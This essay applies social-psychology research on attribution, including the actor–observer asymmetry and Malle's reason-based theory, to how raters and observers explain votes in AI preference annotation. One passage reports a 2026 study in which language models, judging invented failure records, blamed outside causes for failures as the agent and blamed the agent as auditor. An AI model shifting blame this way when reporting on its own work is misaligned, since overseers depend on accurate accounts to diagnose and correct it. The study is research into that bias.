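# Third-Party Attribution and First-Person Reasons in Preference Annotation

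## What is being compared: a chooser's reasons and an observer's guesses

In preference annotation, a person, called the chooser, judges which of two or more AI outputs is better. Developers use these judgments to train language models and to compare them. The chooser often records only the choice. Anyone who later wants to know the reason can ask the chooser or turn to an observer, a person or language model that infers a likely explanation from the outputs and the recorded choice. Social psychologists call an explanation of someone's behavior an attribution, and since the 1950s they have studied how people arrive at them.

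### One choice and three explanations

In an invented case, Dana, a paid rater, reads two answers about how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Both recommend blotting, cold water and dish soap. Answer A is 60 words long, uses numbered steps and warns that a hot dryer will set the stain. Answer B is 140 words long, uses ordinary paragraphs and has no warning. Dana picks A and writes in the comment box that it warned her about the dryer. A colleague who sees only the two answers and the vote guesses that Dana wanted the shorter one.

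Suppose Dana has also judged 100 other pairs. In each pair, just one of the two answers has numbered steps, just one has a warning, and one is shorter than the other. These three features vary independently. Dana picked the answer with steps 88 times, the answer with the warning 52 times and the shorter answer 49 times. The last two counts are close to chance. So the numbered steps predict Dana's choices, though neither she nor her colleague mentioned them.

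A feature that predicts votes may not cause them. Answers with numbered steps might also tend to have plainer sentences, and Dana might like the sentences rather than the steps. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), a study of language models' own preferences among questions and tasks, acknowledges this weakness in its labels and notes that experiments on people share it. A researcher could address it by changing one feature and keeping the others constant. For example, they could retype A as paragraphs and B as steps, without changing the wording, and see whether Dana's vote changes.

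Suppose the researcher does this with ten pairs like the first, and Dana votes for whichever response has the steps every time. She attributes nine of her votes to the warning and one to the layout. Three observers then explain the same ten votes.

| Who explains | Reasons given | Matches Dana's reason | Matches the experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dana | warning 9, layout 1 | | 1 of 10 |
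| First observer | the same as Dana, vote by vote | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Second observer | layout 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Third observer | length 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The third column measures agreement, or how closely a chooser's and an observer's explanations match. The fourth measures accuracy, or how closely an explanation matches what influenced the choice. The first observer agrees with Dana perfectly, and both are wrong nine times out of ten. The second observer would score very poorly in a study that checked observers only against choosers. Agreement is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that we have separate reasons to trust the chooser.

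(The scoring is cruder than real life, since it allows each vote a single cause. Most choices have several, and a fairer test would compare how much weight each explanation gives to each feature with how much weight the feature had.)

### What a vote leaves out

In the standard procedure, as *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) describes it, annotators see a pair of model outputs and indicate which is better by criteria such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Developers can then train a reward model, a model that gives any output a numerical score, on the votes. The usual assumption about how scores relate to votes is the Bradley–Terry model. If R(A) and R(B) are the scores of the two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

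P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the recorded votes as closely as possible. Each probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. For example, a 2-point lead for A gives a probability of about 0.88.

A single vote can't reveal a chooser's weights when the score has several parts. Suppose an answer earns points for having steps, carrying a warning and being short. If Dana's true weights are 2 for steps and 0 for the rest, A leads B by 2 and she picks it with probability 0.88. The lead and the probability are the same if she puts all the weight on the warning or on brevity, or splits it among all three, so her vote for A fits each of these weightings equally well. Telling them apart takes many votes on pairs where the features don't all favor the same answer.

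An observer who has to explain one vote can therefore choose among several plausible explanations. The method in *From Weights to Words* (2026) uses this by prompting a language model to list several distinct reasons someone might choose item A over item B, and then several for the opposite choice. In one version of the prompt, the model must also say what kind of person would have each reason.

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, use mushrooms to illustrate what a comparison leaves out. A comparison can show that a forager thinks one mushroom is better than another, but not that the forager chose it because green mushrooms taste zestier. A chef who cares about flavour and a collector who wants something exotic-looking may cast the same vote. So they propose asking the chooser which features mattered, and they draw two conclusions from the reply. If a forager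 cites colour and shape, those features mattered to the choice. Leaving out weight suggests that it is irrelevant, in which case the preference should stay the same if the two mushrooms swapped weights. The method adds the swapped pair to the training data with the original vote, so one comparison with a reason yields several comparisons without further questions.

In simulations with six mushroom features, reward models trained this way needed fewer comparisons than models trained on votes alone. The gain was largest when only one of the six features mattered. A study with 36 people gave similar results, and those who described the important features did not take significantly longer than those who only voted. But Peng and colleagues gave the participants scoring rules, trained them to compute how tasty each mushroom was, and asked for preferences that followed the rules, so the reasons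 participants gave came from those rules rather than their own tastes. The results are good evidence that true reasons are useful to a reward model, but they don't show whether people can give true reasons for their own choices.

If a developer took Dana's comment about the dryer at face value, the method would treat layout and length as irrelevant to her. It would then generate a new pair in which the answer with the warning is in paragraphs and the answer without it is in steps, and label the first as preferred. The retyped pairs suggest that Dana would have picked the answer in steps. Under this method, a wrong reason therefore adds false preference labels to the reward model's training data, while a missing reason only leaves it with less data.

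Some preferences may not break down into features. Peng and colleagues mention a person who prefers a football to a basketball but has no separate opinion about bounciness, colour or size. An observer can always name a feature, but the person would have no feature-based reason for it to match.

### Reasons, causes and justifications

So far "reason" has meant several different things. Knobe and Malle, in *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior*, use it for the beliefs, desires and valuings in light of which a person forms an intention to act. In their example, a mother, Jessie, punishes her son. Two possible explanations are "Because she thought that he was the one who broke the window" and "Because she is a tyrant." Only the first gives her reason, since she could have reasoned from the broken window to the punishment. The second gives a factor in what Knobe and Malle call the causal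 history of her reason, the background from which it came. A tyrannical temper may have helped bring about the punishment, but Jessie would hardly have reasoned from it.

Numbered steps could be a reason for Dana's vote or only a cause of it. Perhaps she pictured herself at the sink with a wet shirt and thought that steps would be easier to follow, in which case the layout was a consideration she acted on. Or perhaps the steps made answer A feel clearer without her ever thinking about them, in which case the layout caused her vote but wasn't her reason for it. The 88 votes out of 100 and the results for the ten retyped pairs would be the same either way. An experiment of this kind can show that a feature affected the choice without showing whether the chooser had it in mind.

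A justification is a consideration that supports a choice, and a person can offer it afterwards whether or not it played any part at the time. The warning about the dryer justifies preferring A, because A is the safer advice for the shirt. If Dana noticed the warning only when she reached the comment box, she is justifying her vote without explaining why she cast it. She need not be lying, since people can sincerely give explanations that do not reflect what produced their choices, which psychologists call confabulation. The wording of the form may matter too, because "Why is A better?" is a request for a justification, and a rater can answer it well without remembering how they chose.

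Knobe and Malle think that people's greatest advantage over observers is in knowing their own reasons. But they say only that people typically know "(or believe they know)" why they acted. That qualification matters in Dana's case, because someone who wrongly believed she knew her reasons would fill in the comment box just as readily as someone who knew them.

### How an observer gets from an act to a cause

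The study of observers' explanations goes back to Fritz Heider's *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958). In *Causal Conceptions in Social Explanation and Moral Evaluation*, Alicke, Mandel and colleagues (2015) describe Heider's observer as working backwards from an event to what the person contributed (ability, desire, effort) and what the environment contributed. In Dana's case, a liking for steps belongs to the person, while a rule in the annotation guidelines telling raters to favour answers with safety warnings is part of the environment.

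Later researchers built on this division, including Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett, who proposed in 1972 that people tend to explain their own acts by the situation and other people's acts by character. Malle and Ickes (2000), in *Fritz Heider*, argue that it was the wrong thing to build on. On their reading, Heider cared more about whether an act was intentional, and he counted motives and intentions, as well as lasting traits, among the things an observer looks for. This matters in practice for annotation. If Dana's finger slipped and she clicked A by accident, her vote has a cause that lies in Dana, but there is no reason behind it for anyone to recover.

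In 1965, Jones and Keith Davis proposed inferring the intention behind a choice from what the chosen option had that the rejected option lacked. Simply Psychology's *Attribution Theory* gives the example of someone who turns down a well-paid desk job for a badly paid one with a lot of travel. The observer infers a taste for adventure because only the second job offered travel.

For Dana, the rule removes blotting, cold water and soap, which both answers recommend. The steps, the brevity and the warning remain as candidates, and the colleague guessed one of them. Jones and Davis add that a choice most people would approve of reveals little about the person who makes it. Nearly everyone would like to save the shirt, so on this principle the warning is the least revealing of the three. But the principle is meant for finding out what is distinctive about Dana, and she can still have acted on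 a reason that everybody shares. A researcher could narrow the candidates further by giving B the same warning and cutting it to 60 words, so that only the layout differed.

The inference also depends on the chooser having been free to choose. Jones and Harris (1967) explain that Jones and Davis call an inference correspondent when the same description fits both the act and the attribute inferred from it, as when an observer infers from a cautious choice that the chooser is cautious. If the guidelines require raters to favour warnings, a vote for A may show only that the rater followed them. Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, state the general rule that an observer should not infer a disposition from an act when the situation is strong enough to produce it. People often break this rule. Jones and Harris had students read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Students who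 learned that a debate coach had assigned the writer's side still inferred that the writer leaned the way the essay did, though much less strongly than students who thought the writer had chosen freely. An observer who reads raters' votes without allowing for their instructions could make the same mistake. Alicke and colleagues caution that the error is far from inevitable.

Harold Kelley's 1967 model requires more than one observation. An observer considers consensus (whether other people respond to the thing in the same way), distinctiveness (whether this person reserves the response for this thing) and consistency (whether the person responds the same way each time). Suppose that only 4 of 20 other raters prefer A to B, that Dana picks the answer with steps in 88 of 100 other pairs, and that she picks A again whenever she sees the pair. Consensus and distinctiveness are low and consistency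 is high, so the observer attributes the choice to Dana. If 19 of the 20 had picked A, and Dana had shown no preference for steps in other pairs, the observer would attribute it to answer A. If she picked A on Monday but B on Tuesday and Wednesday, the most likely cause would be something about Monday.

In *The How and What of Why*, McArthur (1972) tested whether people reason like this. She gave Yale undergraduates 16 short statements, such as one saying that John laughs at a comedian, and asked what probably caused each response. She gave 64 students added information on all three of Kelley's points. Another 23 got only the statements. When consensus and distinctiveness were low and consistency was high, students attributed the response to the person 86% of the time, against 24% for those with no added information. When all three were high, they attributed it to the comedian (or whatever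 the person was responding to) 61% of the time, against 18%. Consensus had the smallest effect of the three on attributions to the person, although Alicke and colleagues think later writers exaggerated how much people neglect it.

An observer who sees one vote by one rater is like the 23 students in McArthur's experiment who did not have the relevant facts and spread their answers over all the available causes. Her other students were given those facts in writing, and she noted that the experiment could not show whether people would look for such facts unprompted. The experiment also did not test how people explain their own behaviour.

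Before an observer can use Kelley's model to pick out a feature, they must also decide how to describe Dana's choice, since the model counts how often she does "the same thing" with other pairs. She picks the answer with steps nearly every time, but the answer with the warning only about half the time, as expected by chance. An observer with enough votes can try each description and keep the one that fits, which is roughly what a statistical model does when it estimates weights from preference data. This still locates a cause in the person, but Alicke and colleagues point out that Kelley's scheme has no place for intentions and motives. An observer could therefore apply it faultlessly to Dana's whole record and not know whether she ever chose an answer because it came in steps.

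## Explaining your own choice and a friend's: the 1973 study and its later tests

Dana explained her vote by pointing to the answer's warning about the dryer. An observer might explain the same vote by something about Dana, such as a cautious temperament. In *The actor and the observer* (1971, often cited as 1972), Jones and Nisbett proposed a general pattern in which the person who acts (the actor) tends to point to the demands of the situation, while observers tend to point to the actor's lasting dispositions. Psychologists call this the actor–observer asymmetry.

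### Why actors and observers might differ

According to O'Connor (1984), *Trait Ascription, Causal Attribution and the Actor-Observer Hypothesis*, a master's thesis that reviews the early evidence, one of Jones and Nisbett's explanations was that actors know how much their own behaviour varies from one situation to the next. Someone who talks freely at home but hardly at all in meetings is unlikely to attribute their silence in a meeting to being a quiet person, but a stranger at the meeting might well do so.

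The other explanation concerns attention. Actors mostly look outward, at surroundings that keep changing and making demands on them. To an observer, the actor is the moving figure and the surroundings are background. (Jones and Nisbett also suggested that people like to see others as having fixed traits because it makes them easier to predict, though it is less clear how this would affect actors.)

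In 1973, Michael Storms tested the attention explanation directly by having pairs of people hold a conversation while two observers watched, one for each speaker. Speakers who then watched a video of the other person, or no video, explained their own behaviour as the hypothesis predicts, but those who watched a video of themselves attributed more of it to their own dispositions than their observers did. This suggests that the asymmetry depends on where people are looking. However, O'Connor also cites a replication by Uleman and colleagues that found no effects.

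The information explanation predicts that the better you know someone, the less you will explain their behaviour by their dispositions. By 1984, the evidence was mixed. In the usual experiment, people described themselves, a best friend and an acquaintance by choosing between opposite traits or "depends on the situation". Some studies found that people chose that last option more often for the friend than for the acquaintance, as predicted, while another found the opposite.

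Neither explanation fits preference annotation well. An observer working from a recorded vote sees the two answers but does not watch Dana choose. As for information, a stranger with one vote knows nothing about how Dana's choices vary, but an observer who has read her other 100 votes may know more about her habits than she does.

### Girlfriends and best friends

The best-known evidence for the asymmetry is a 1973 study by Nisbett, Caputo, Legant and Marecek. They asked men why they had chosen their girlfriends and their college majors, and why their best friends had chosen theirs. According to Lumen Learning's teaching text *Social Psychology and Self-Presentation*, men explaining their own choice of girlfriend gave reasons about her, such as her being intelligent, funny or kind, about twice as often as reasons about themselves, such as a need for companionship.

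When the same men explained their best friend's choice, the two kinds of reason were almost equally common. They still mentioned the girlfriend's personality, but they also gave reasons like "He needs someone to calm him down." Dispositions made up a larger share of the reasons the men gave for their friends' choices than for their own, but they were not the main explanation.

The study compares how people talk about themselves with how they talk about a friend. It does not measure agreement or accuracy. Suppose Tom says that he chose Anna because she is funny, and that his friend Joe chose Beth because Joe needs calming down. Tom is explaining two different choices, so neither explanation can be checked against the other. The way people talk about themselves and the way they talk about a friend could differ even if everyone's explanations were correct.

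### "She is warm" and "he needs warmth"

In the coding, the girlfriend is part of the man's situation because she is external to him, so "she is warm" is a situational reason and "he needs warmth" is a dispositional one. But the two sentences may describe the same fact. Warmth can explain his choice only if she has it and he likes it, so a full explanation has to include both. Each sentence states one and leaves the listener to infer the other.

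A man who is asked about his own girlfriend has little reason to mention his own tastes, since he obviously likes the qualities he is praising. When he talks about his friend, he may need to say what the friend likes. If so, some of the difference between the two sets of answers comes from what people bother to say, and they may have the same causes in mind in both cases.

The same problem would affect anyone who coded raters' comments this way. Dana writes, "It warned me about the dryer." If an observer writes, "This rater cares about safety warnings," the coder assigns Dana's explanation to the situation and the observer's to the person, although both name the same feature. If the observer instead writes, "It was shorter," the coder assigns both to the situation, even though Dana mentioned the warning and the observer mentioned length. Whether two explanations fall in the same category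 is therefore a poor guide to whether they give the same reason.

The wording may still carry some information. "She is warm" hints that most people would like her (high consensus, in Kelley's model), whereas "he needs warmth" hints that another man might not (low consensus). The difference matters to a developer who wants to know whether other raters would vote as Dana did. But a researcher could check whether people meant this by asking them how many others would make the same choice, instead of inferring it from the grammar of their answers.

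O'Connor also objects to testing the asymmetry by having people choose between a trait and "depends on the situation", as Nisbett and his colleagues did in 1973 and other researchers have done. Calling a friend generous may only summarise how he usually behaves, without saying that generosity caused any particular act. O'Connor thinks that the failure to separate describing people from explaining what they do may account for the "weak and mixed evidence" for the hypothesis. His own experiment, with both strangers and friends, tentatively supported treating the two as separate but did not support the idea that familiarity matters.

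### The average over 173 studies

In 2006 Malle published a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier results, covering 173 studies of the asymmetry. He expressed the results as values of d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals' scores vary:

d = (observers' average − actors' average) / standard deviation.

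Here the scores measure how far people favour the person over the situation as an explanation, so a positive d supports Jones and Nisbett and a negative d goes against them. Suppose the scores are on a seven-point scale and have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If d is 0.5, which psychologists usually call a medium effect, observers score 0.75 points higher than actors on average. A randomly chosen observer then scores higher than a randomly chosen actor about 64% of the time, assuming both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width.

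Malle's averages ranged from d = −0.016 to d = 0.095. At the top of that range, observers would score only 0.14 points higher than actors on the same scale, and a random observer would outscore a random actor about 53% of the time. At the bottom, the figure is slightly under 50%. When he corrected for possible publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results more readily than null ones, the average fell to zero. Textbooks had kept citing a few supportive studies, including those by Storms and by Nisbett and his colleagues, and had left out many that found no effect or the opposite effect.

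Malle found two real effects that cancel out to an average of zero. Actors blamed the situation more than observers did for negative events, as the asymmetry predicts, but the pattern reversed for positive events, where actors gave themselves more of the credit. This looks like self-serving bias, which Lumen Learning illustrates with a student who attributes a top exam mark to being smart rather than to an easy exam. Jones and Nisbett's claim was different because it was meant to cover good and bad outcomes alike.

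A vote between two answers about wine stains is neither a success nor a failure, so it is hard to say which way this bias would push Dana. The bias might matter more if a supervisor told her that her vote contradicted everyone else's and asked her to explain it. She might then blame unclear guidelines while the supervisor blamed carelessness.

Language models show something similar when they explain failures. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 200 invented records of AI agents failing at tasks, written so that either the agent or something outside it could be at fault. Six models judged each record twice, once as the agent reflecting on its own work and once as an outside auditor, and each time had to choose between an internal and an external cause.

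In the 100 records of two agents working together, the models blamed outside causes when they were the actor and the agent when they were the observer in 23 to 31 cases. They did the opposite in only 3 to 10. In the 100 records of an agent working with a human user, the first pattern appeared in 5 to 29 cases. GPT-5.1 had the lowest count because it blamed the agent in both roles 94 times.

The model read the same record in both roles, so a difference in information about the case cannot explain the result. Li and colleagues think that models pick up the bias from human writing. But all the records describe failures, which is where Malle found the asymmetry in people too, so the experiment is weak evidence about how a model would explain an ordinary preference.

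Li and colleagues also ran tests in which they knew the cause of each failure. An agent answered financial questions using documents retrieved by another system. If the necessary evidence was missing, the cause was external, and if the evidence was there but the answer was wrong, the cause was internal. One model, QwQ-32B, gave the same diagnosis as actor and as observer about 82% of the time, but its diagnoses were correct only 55% of the time. A smaller model that Li and colleagues trained to reach the same conclusion in either role was consistent 88% of the time and correct 71% of the time.

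### What survives of the 1973 result

Malle found that the asymmetry did appear when the actor and observer were close to each other and when researchers coded explanations that people had given in their own words. It also appeared when people explained hypothetical events or when the actor seemed highly unusual. The men in the 1973 study wrote about their best friends in their own words, so the study meets two of these conditions. The meta-analysis gives no reason to think that the 1973 result was a fluke, but it does undermine the general law that textbooks have drawn from that result and that Lumen Learning still presents.

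The result for close pairs is still a problem for Jones and Nisbett's explanation. If observers cite dispositions because they know too little about how the actor's behaviour varies, best friends should show the asymmetry less than strangers do. Malle found it among intimates but not in general. Perhaps people have more to say about a close friend's needs. A man who says that his friend needs calming down may be drawing on years of acquaintance, so his answer may reflect more knowledge than a stranger's would.

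The result for free responses has at least two possible explanations. Open questions may pick up a real difference that rating scales miss, since scales limit people to the researcher's categories. Or the difference may come partly from the coding. On a rating scale, a man can say how much his choice was due to him and how much to his girlfriend. In a free response, the coder decides this from his wording and counts "she is warm" as situational, whatever he thinks about his own part in the choice. The meta-analysis does not show which explanation is right.

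The asymmetry has had some support since 2006. Böhm and Pfister (2015), in *How people explain their own and others’ behavior*, asked people to explain behaviour described in written episodes, and independent coders sorted the free responses into seven categories. Dispositions made up 47 of the 458 explanations by actors (10%) and 99 of the 455 by observers (22%). Another category, stimulus attributes, covered features of the person or thing that the behaviour is directed at, such as the beauty of a picture that someone admires. These made up 164 of the actors' explanations (36%) and 87 of the observers' (19%). Actors and observers did not differ in explaining outcomes, such as failing an exam, or events, such as accidents.

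The differences are sizeable and in the direction Jones and Nisbett predicted. But the study again used coded free responses, so it confirms the asymmetry in the kind of study where Malle had already found it and does not overturn his overall average. A girlfriend's warmth and an answer's numbered steps would both count as stimulus attributes, and the same coding problem applies to both.

It may also matter whether the same person explains both choices. *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?* reports three replications of a related finding, that people think their own decisions and life events are less predictable than other people's. The effect was smaller than in the original study, and it was very weak or absent when the same participants rated both themselves and others. The paper suggests that people correct the bias when they can compare the two judgments. The men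 in the 1973 study could make this comparison, and their answers still differed. In annotation, the rater and the observer are usually separate people, so neither has a second judgment of their own to compare.

Böhm and Pfister make a further distinction that bears on how to ask raters for reasons. In their model, people explain an action by its goal, but they explain a passing state, such as an emotion or an evaluation, by a disposition, an event or an attribute of the stimulus. Choosing a girlfriend is an action, while liking her is a state. If asked "Why did you vote for A?", Dana could say that she wanted to save the shirt, and if asked "Why did A seem better?", she could say that it had a warning. She could truthfully give both replies, though the first is about her and the second is about the answer. Malle replaced the division between person and situation with a theory based on the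 actor's beliefs and desires.

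## Reasons, beliefs and desires: the 2007 studies of how explanations differ

In *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (2007), Malle, Knobe and Nelson tested this newer theory and Jones and Nisbett's on the same sets of explanations. Both theories predict that actors and observers explain behaviour differently, but they sort explanations into different categories, so the same data can support one theory and not the other.

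### How people explain what they do on purpose

In the newer theory, the kind of explanation people give depends on whether they think the behaviour was intentional. Anne's wish to do well in a test could explain both why she studied all night and why she was nervous about the result. The wish was her reason for studying, because she chose to study, but it only caused her nervousness, which she did not choose.

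People can explain an intentional act by giving the actor's reason or the causal history of that reason, as in the case of Jessie and the broken window. In a reason explanation, the speaker assumes that the actor was aware of the reason. It makes little sense to say that Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped her paint her room, but that she didn't know he had helped. The speaker also assumes that the reason made the act sensible to the actor, as going running is sensible to someone who wants to get fit and believes that running will achieve this. A causal history, such as Jessie's tyrannical temper, requires neither assumption.

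Reasons can be beliefs, desires or valuings. A belief can be true or false, a desire can be fulfilled, and a valuing is an attitude, such as liking, that is not true or false and cannot be fulfilled. People can mark a reason with a verb such as "thinks" or "wants", or leave the verb out. In an example from Knobe and Malle, a woman takes an umbrella "because it's going to rain" or "because she thinks it's going to rain". Both versions give the same belief as her reason, but leaving out "she thinks" implies that rain is coming, while including it leaves room for doubt.

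A coder using the older scheme would put these two versions in different categories (situation and person) even though they give the same reason, as with "she is warm" and "he needs warmth". The older scheme can also group explanations that have little in common. "I yelled at him because he broke the window" and "I yelled at him because it was so hot" both count as situational, although only the broken window is likely to have been a reason for yelling.

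### The predicted differences

Malle and colleagues predicted three differences:

- **Reason asymmetry:** actors give more reasons and fewer causal histories than observers do.
- **Belief asymmetry:** when they give reasons, actors cite more beliefs and fewer desires.
- **Marker asymmetry:** when they cite beliefs, actors leave more of them unmarked.

They proposed that these differences come from access to information and the wish to make a good impression. Actors can normally remember what they considered when they decided to act, whereas observers have to work it out. Beliefs are especially hard to work out because they often concern details that only the actor noticed, while a desire may be obvious from the act itself or from social custom. Giving reasons also makes a person look rational and in control, and actors usually care more about this than observers do.

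The marker asymmetry has another explanation. Someone who turns on a sprinkler is thinking about the dry plants, not about their own belief that the plants are dry, so they naturally explain the action by saying "the plants were dry". An observer is thinking about the other person's belief and is more likely to say "she thought the plants were dry".

### Coding Dana's comment and a colleague's guess

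Participants in these studies explained everyday behaviour, such as telling a lie or helping a friend. None of them rated AI outputs, so applying the scheme to Dana's vote is only an illustration.

*F.EX A Coding Scheme for Folk Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, 2000) has coders first decide whether the explainer sees the behaviour as intentional. If so, they decide whether the explanation shows why the actor meant to do it or only how the actor managed to. ("She had a lot of coffee" may explain how Phoebe finished her work, but not why she wanted to.) If it shows why, coders decide whether the actor had the cited factor in mind when choosing to act. They record a reason if the actor did, and a causal history otherwise.

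Dana chose A and wrote, "It warned me about the dryer." She voted on purpose, and her comment presents the warning as something she considered. The manual suggests checking this by adding "and that was her reason for choosing" to the explanation. The addition sounds fine after "It warned her about the dryer" but not after "She is cautious."

So Dana gave a reason. It is a belief, since it could be true or false that the answer contained a warning, and it is unmarked, since she didn't write "I thought". The manual's code is 422, where the 4 stands for unmarked, the first 2 for content about the situation and the last 2 for a belief. (Because of the word "me", another coder might choose 432, for content about both Dana and the situation.)

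Her colleague guessed, "She wanted the shorter one." This is a marked desire with content about the situation (code 321). The two explanations fit the belief asymmetry, since the actor gave a belief and the observer gave a desire, but one invented pair is not evidence for it. The colleague could have explained the same vote in many other ways.

| Explanation of Dana's vote | Code in the newer scheme | Older scheme, by wording |
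| --- | --- | --- |
| Dana: "It warned me about the dryer" | reason: unmarked belief | situation |
| Observer: "She thought the warning was useful" | reason: marked belief | person |
| Observer: "She wanted the shorter one" | reason: marked desire | person |
| Observer: "She liked the numbered steps" | reason: valuing | person |
| Observer: "She is a cautious person" | causal history: trait | person |
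| Observer: "It was the end of her shift" | causal history: situation | situation |

Unlike the older scheme, the newer one classes both remarks about the warning as beliefs. But it also has no code for the feature someone mentions, so "It was shorter" would get code 422, the same as Dana's comment. A researcher who wants to know whether an observer identified the rater's reason would have to code the features separately.

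### Six studies of everyday explanations

Malle and colleagues always collected explanations in people's own words, the method whose results had most favoured the older hypothesis in Malle's meta-analysis. All the participants were students. In the first study, 139 of them recalled the last time they had tried to explain something they had done or felt, and the last time they had tried to explain someone else's behaviour. A weakness of this design is that people choose different things to explain about themselves and about others. Knobe and Malle report that people tend to explain their own experiences but other people's actions, and these may call for different kinds of explanation.

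In the second study, the researchers therefore chose the behaviours, such as telling a lie, giving to charity or starting to cry. Each of 221 students explained three of them. Some recalled a time when they had done these things themselves, and others recalled someone else doing them.

In the third study, pairs of students talked for about eight minutes at a time about an upsetting or confusing event. The researchers searched the recordings for words such as "because" and found explanations from 71 of the 76 students. The researchers had not asked for explanations, although the students' partners sometimes did. The last three studies repeated the comparison and tested the proposed mechanisms.

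The table gives the results as values of d. Positive values support the newer theory in the first three columns of results and Jones and Nisbett in the last two. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Study | Reason | Belief | Marker | Person–situation | Trait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Recalled behaviour | 0.61* | 0.60* | 1.20* | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 2. Behaviour chosen by researchers | 0.55* | 0.31* | 0.47* | 0.49* | 0.15 |
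| 3. Conversations | 0.69* | 0.49* | 0.54* | 0.03 | 0.88* |
| 4. Surprising or puzzling actions | 0.79* | 0.33* | 0.69* | 0.09 | 0.33* |
| 5. Conflicts | 0.57* | 0.49* | 0.41 | 0.00 | −0.29 |
| 6. Personal stories | 1.03* | 0.71* | 0.42 | −0.05 | −0.43 |
| Average, with three further studies | 0.69* | 0.40* | 0.45* | 0.03 | 0.09 |

These values compare how strongly actors and observers favour reasons over causal histories. In the second study, actors gave an average of 1.27 reasons and 0.23 causal histories for each intentional act, a gap of 1.04. Observers gave 0.99 reasons and 0.42 causal histories, a gap of 0.57. The d of 0.55 is the difference between those gaps in standard deviations. Observers also favoured reasons, giving more than twice as many reasons as causal histories, but less strongly than actors did. At the combined value of 0.69, a randomly chosen actor would favour reasons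 more strongly than a randomly chosen observer about 69% of the time, again assuming bell curves of equal width.

The three new asymmetries appeared in the predicted direction in every study, although the marker asymmetry was not significant in the two smallest samples. The older hypothesis had much less support. The person–situation difference was significant only in the second study, where it came from causal histories and not from explanations of unintentional behaviour. The results for traits varied widely and didn't support Knobe and Malle's 2002 statement, based on early results from this research, that observers seem to use more trait explanations. Traits made up only 5% of all explanations, while about two thirds cited what the actor thought, wanted or felt.

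One reason for caution is that all nine studies came from one research group and all the participants were from North America. Another is that the coding requires judgment, especially about whether something was in the actor's mind. In 86% to 91% of cases, pairs of coders agreed on whether an explanation of an intentional act was a reason or a causal history. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was between 0.64 and 0.79, which is respectable but lower than the 0.81 or above for beliefs and desires. Coders can usually tell from "I" or "she" who is speaking, and they may be more likely to assume that something was in the actor's mind when the actor mentions it. If so, some of the reason asymmetry could come from the coding.

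### Knowing the actor

If observers give fewer reasons because they lack information, people who know the actor well should explain behaviour more as actors do. To test this, the fourth study asked each of 398 students to explain an action of their own that had surprised other people, and a puzzling action by either a stranger or someone they knew well. Knowing the person made almost no difference to the balance between reasons and causal histories (d = 0.08) or between beliefs and desires (d = −0.02). Results were similar in a follow-up in which 56 students explained the behaviour of both strangers and people close to them.

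But these observers had picked the actions themselves, and those explaining a stranger's behavior may have picked actions that were easy to explain. In the fifth study, 50 students each described a conflict with a partner, friend or parent. An experimenter chose 8 to 10 actions and feelings from the description, some the student's and some the other person's, and asked the student to explain them. Other students, who knew neither person, then listened to the recording and explained the same actions and feelings.

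This time, knowing the person did affect how many beliefs people cited. People explaining the behaviour of someone close to them cited an average of 0.98 beliefs and 0.60 desires, while strangers explaining the same behaviour cited 0.60 beliefs and 0.78 desires. For example, one student knew that a guest had asked to stay two nights because of plans with a friend on Saturday morning, while the stranger could only say that the guest was letting the host know. The balance between reasons and causal histories still didn't change. Malle and colleagues suggest that people who know someone well learn about their upbringing and personality as well as their reasons, so they can offer more of both kinds of explanation.

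Malle and colleagues also propose that knowledge increases the use of beliefs only when observers want to present the actor well. They point out that observers in the fourth study chose less flattering behaviour to explain than actors did, whereas in the fifth study the behaviour was about equally flattering for both. This is weak support, because the experimenter chose the behaviour in the fifth study and was trying to balance good and bad. People describing a quarrel also may not want to present the other side well. Malle and colleagues say the idea needs its own experiment.

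### Having been there

The fourth study also compared observers who had seen a stranger do something puzzling with observers who had only heard about it. Seeing the action had almost no effect on the use of reasons or beliefs, but a large effect on markers (d = 1.23). Observers who had seen the action left beliefs unmarked as readily as actors did, while those who had heard about it mostly marked them. Perhaps someone who saw that a woman was hurt doesn't need to add that the people who helped her thought she was hurt. But the comparison included only 14 observers, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

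A colleague who reads both wine-stain answers can see the warning as well as Dana could. On this account, the colleague might write "it had a warning", while someone who knew only her vote and her comment would write "she thought it had a warning". Leaving out "she thought" would show that the colleague could check for the warning, but not that the warning had mattered to Dana.

### Wanting the actor to look good

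Actors and observers may explain actions differently because actors are trying to look sensible and observers have no such stake. In the sixth study, Malle and colleagues tested this by giving both the same purpose. Students told a story from their own lives and then answered questions about why they had done certain things. Other students, who did not know them, listened and answered the same questions about the storyteller. In 15 pairs, both students tried to answer accurately. In the other 14, the experimenter also asked both to present the storyteller as positively as possible without lying.

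| Average number of explanations | Reasons | Causal histories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actors, ordinary instructions | 1.79 | 0.58 |
| Observers, ordinary instructions | 1.04 | 0.93 |
| Actors trying to make a good impression | 1.96 | 0.87 |
| Observers trying to make the actor look good | 1.81 | 0.83 |

When actors and observers shared the same purpose, observers gave nearly as many reasons as actors did. The change came from the observers, since actors who tried to impress gave only slightly more reasons than other actors, and also more causal histories. Malle and colleagues conclude that observers can usually come up with reasons but don't make the effort. But the increase among observers narrowly missed statistical significance, and the groups were small.

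Different purposes don't explain the other two asymmetries. Observers given the positive instructions cited more beliefs and more desires, so the balance between them hardly changed. They also marked more of the beliefs they cited, which widened the marker asymmetry. Malle and colleagues had expected a friendly observer to endorse the actor's beliefs by leaving out the verb. They now think that a phrase such as "she thought" can also help to justify what someone did.

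### Giving a reason and knowing it

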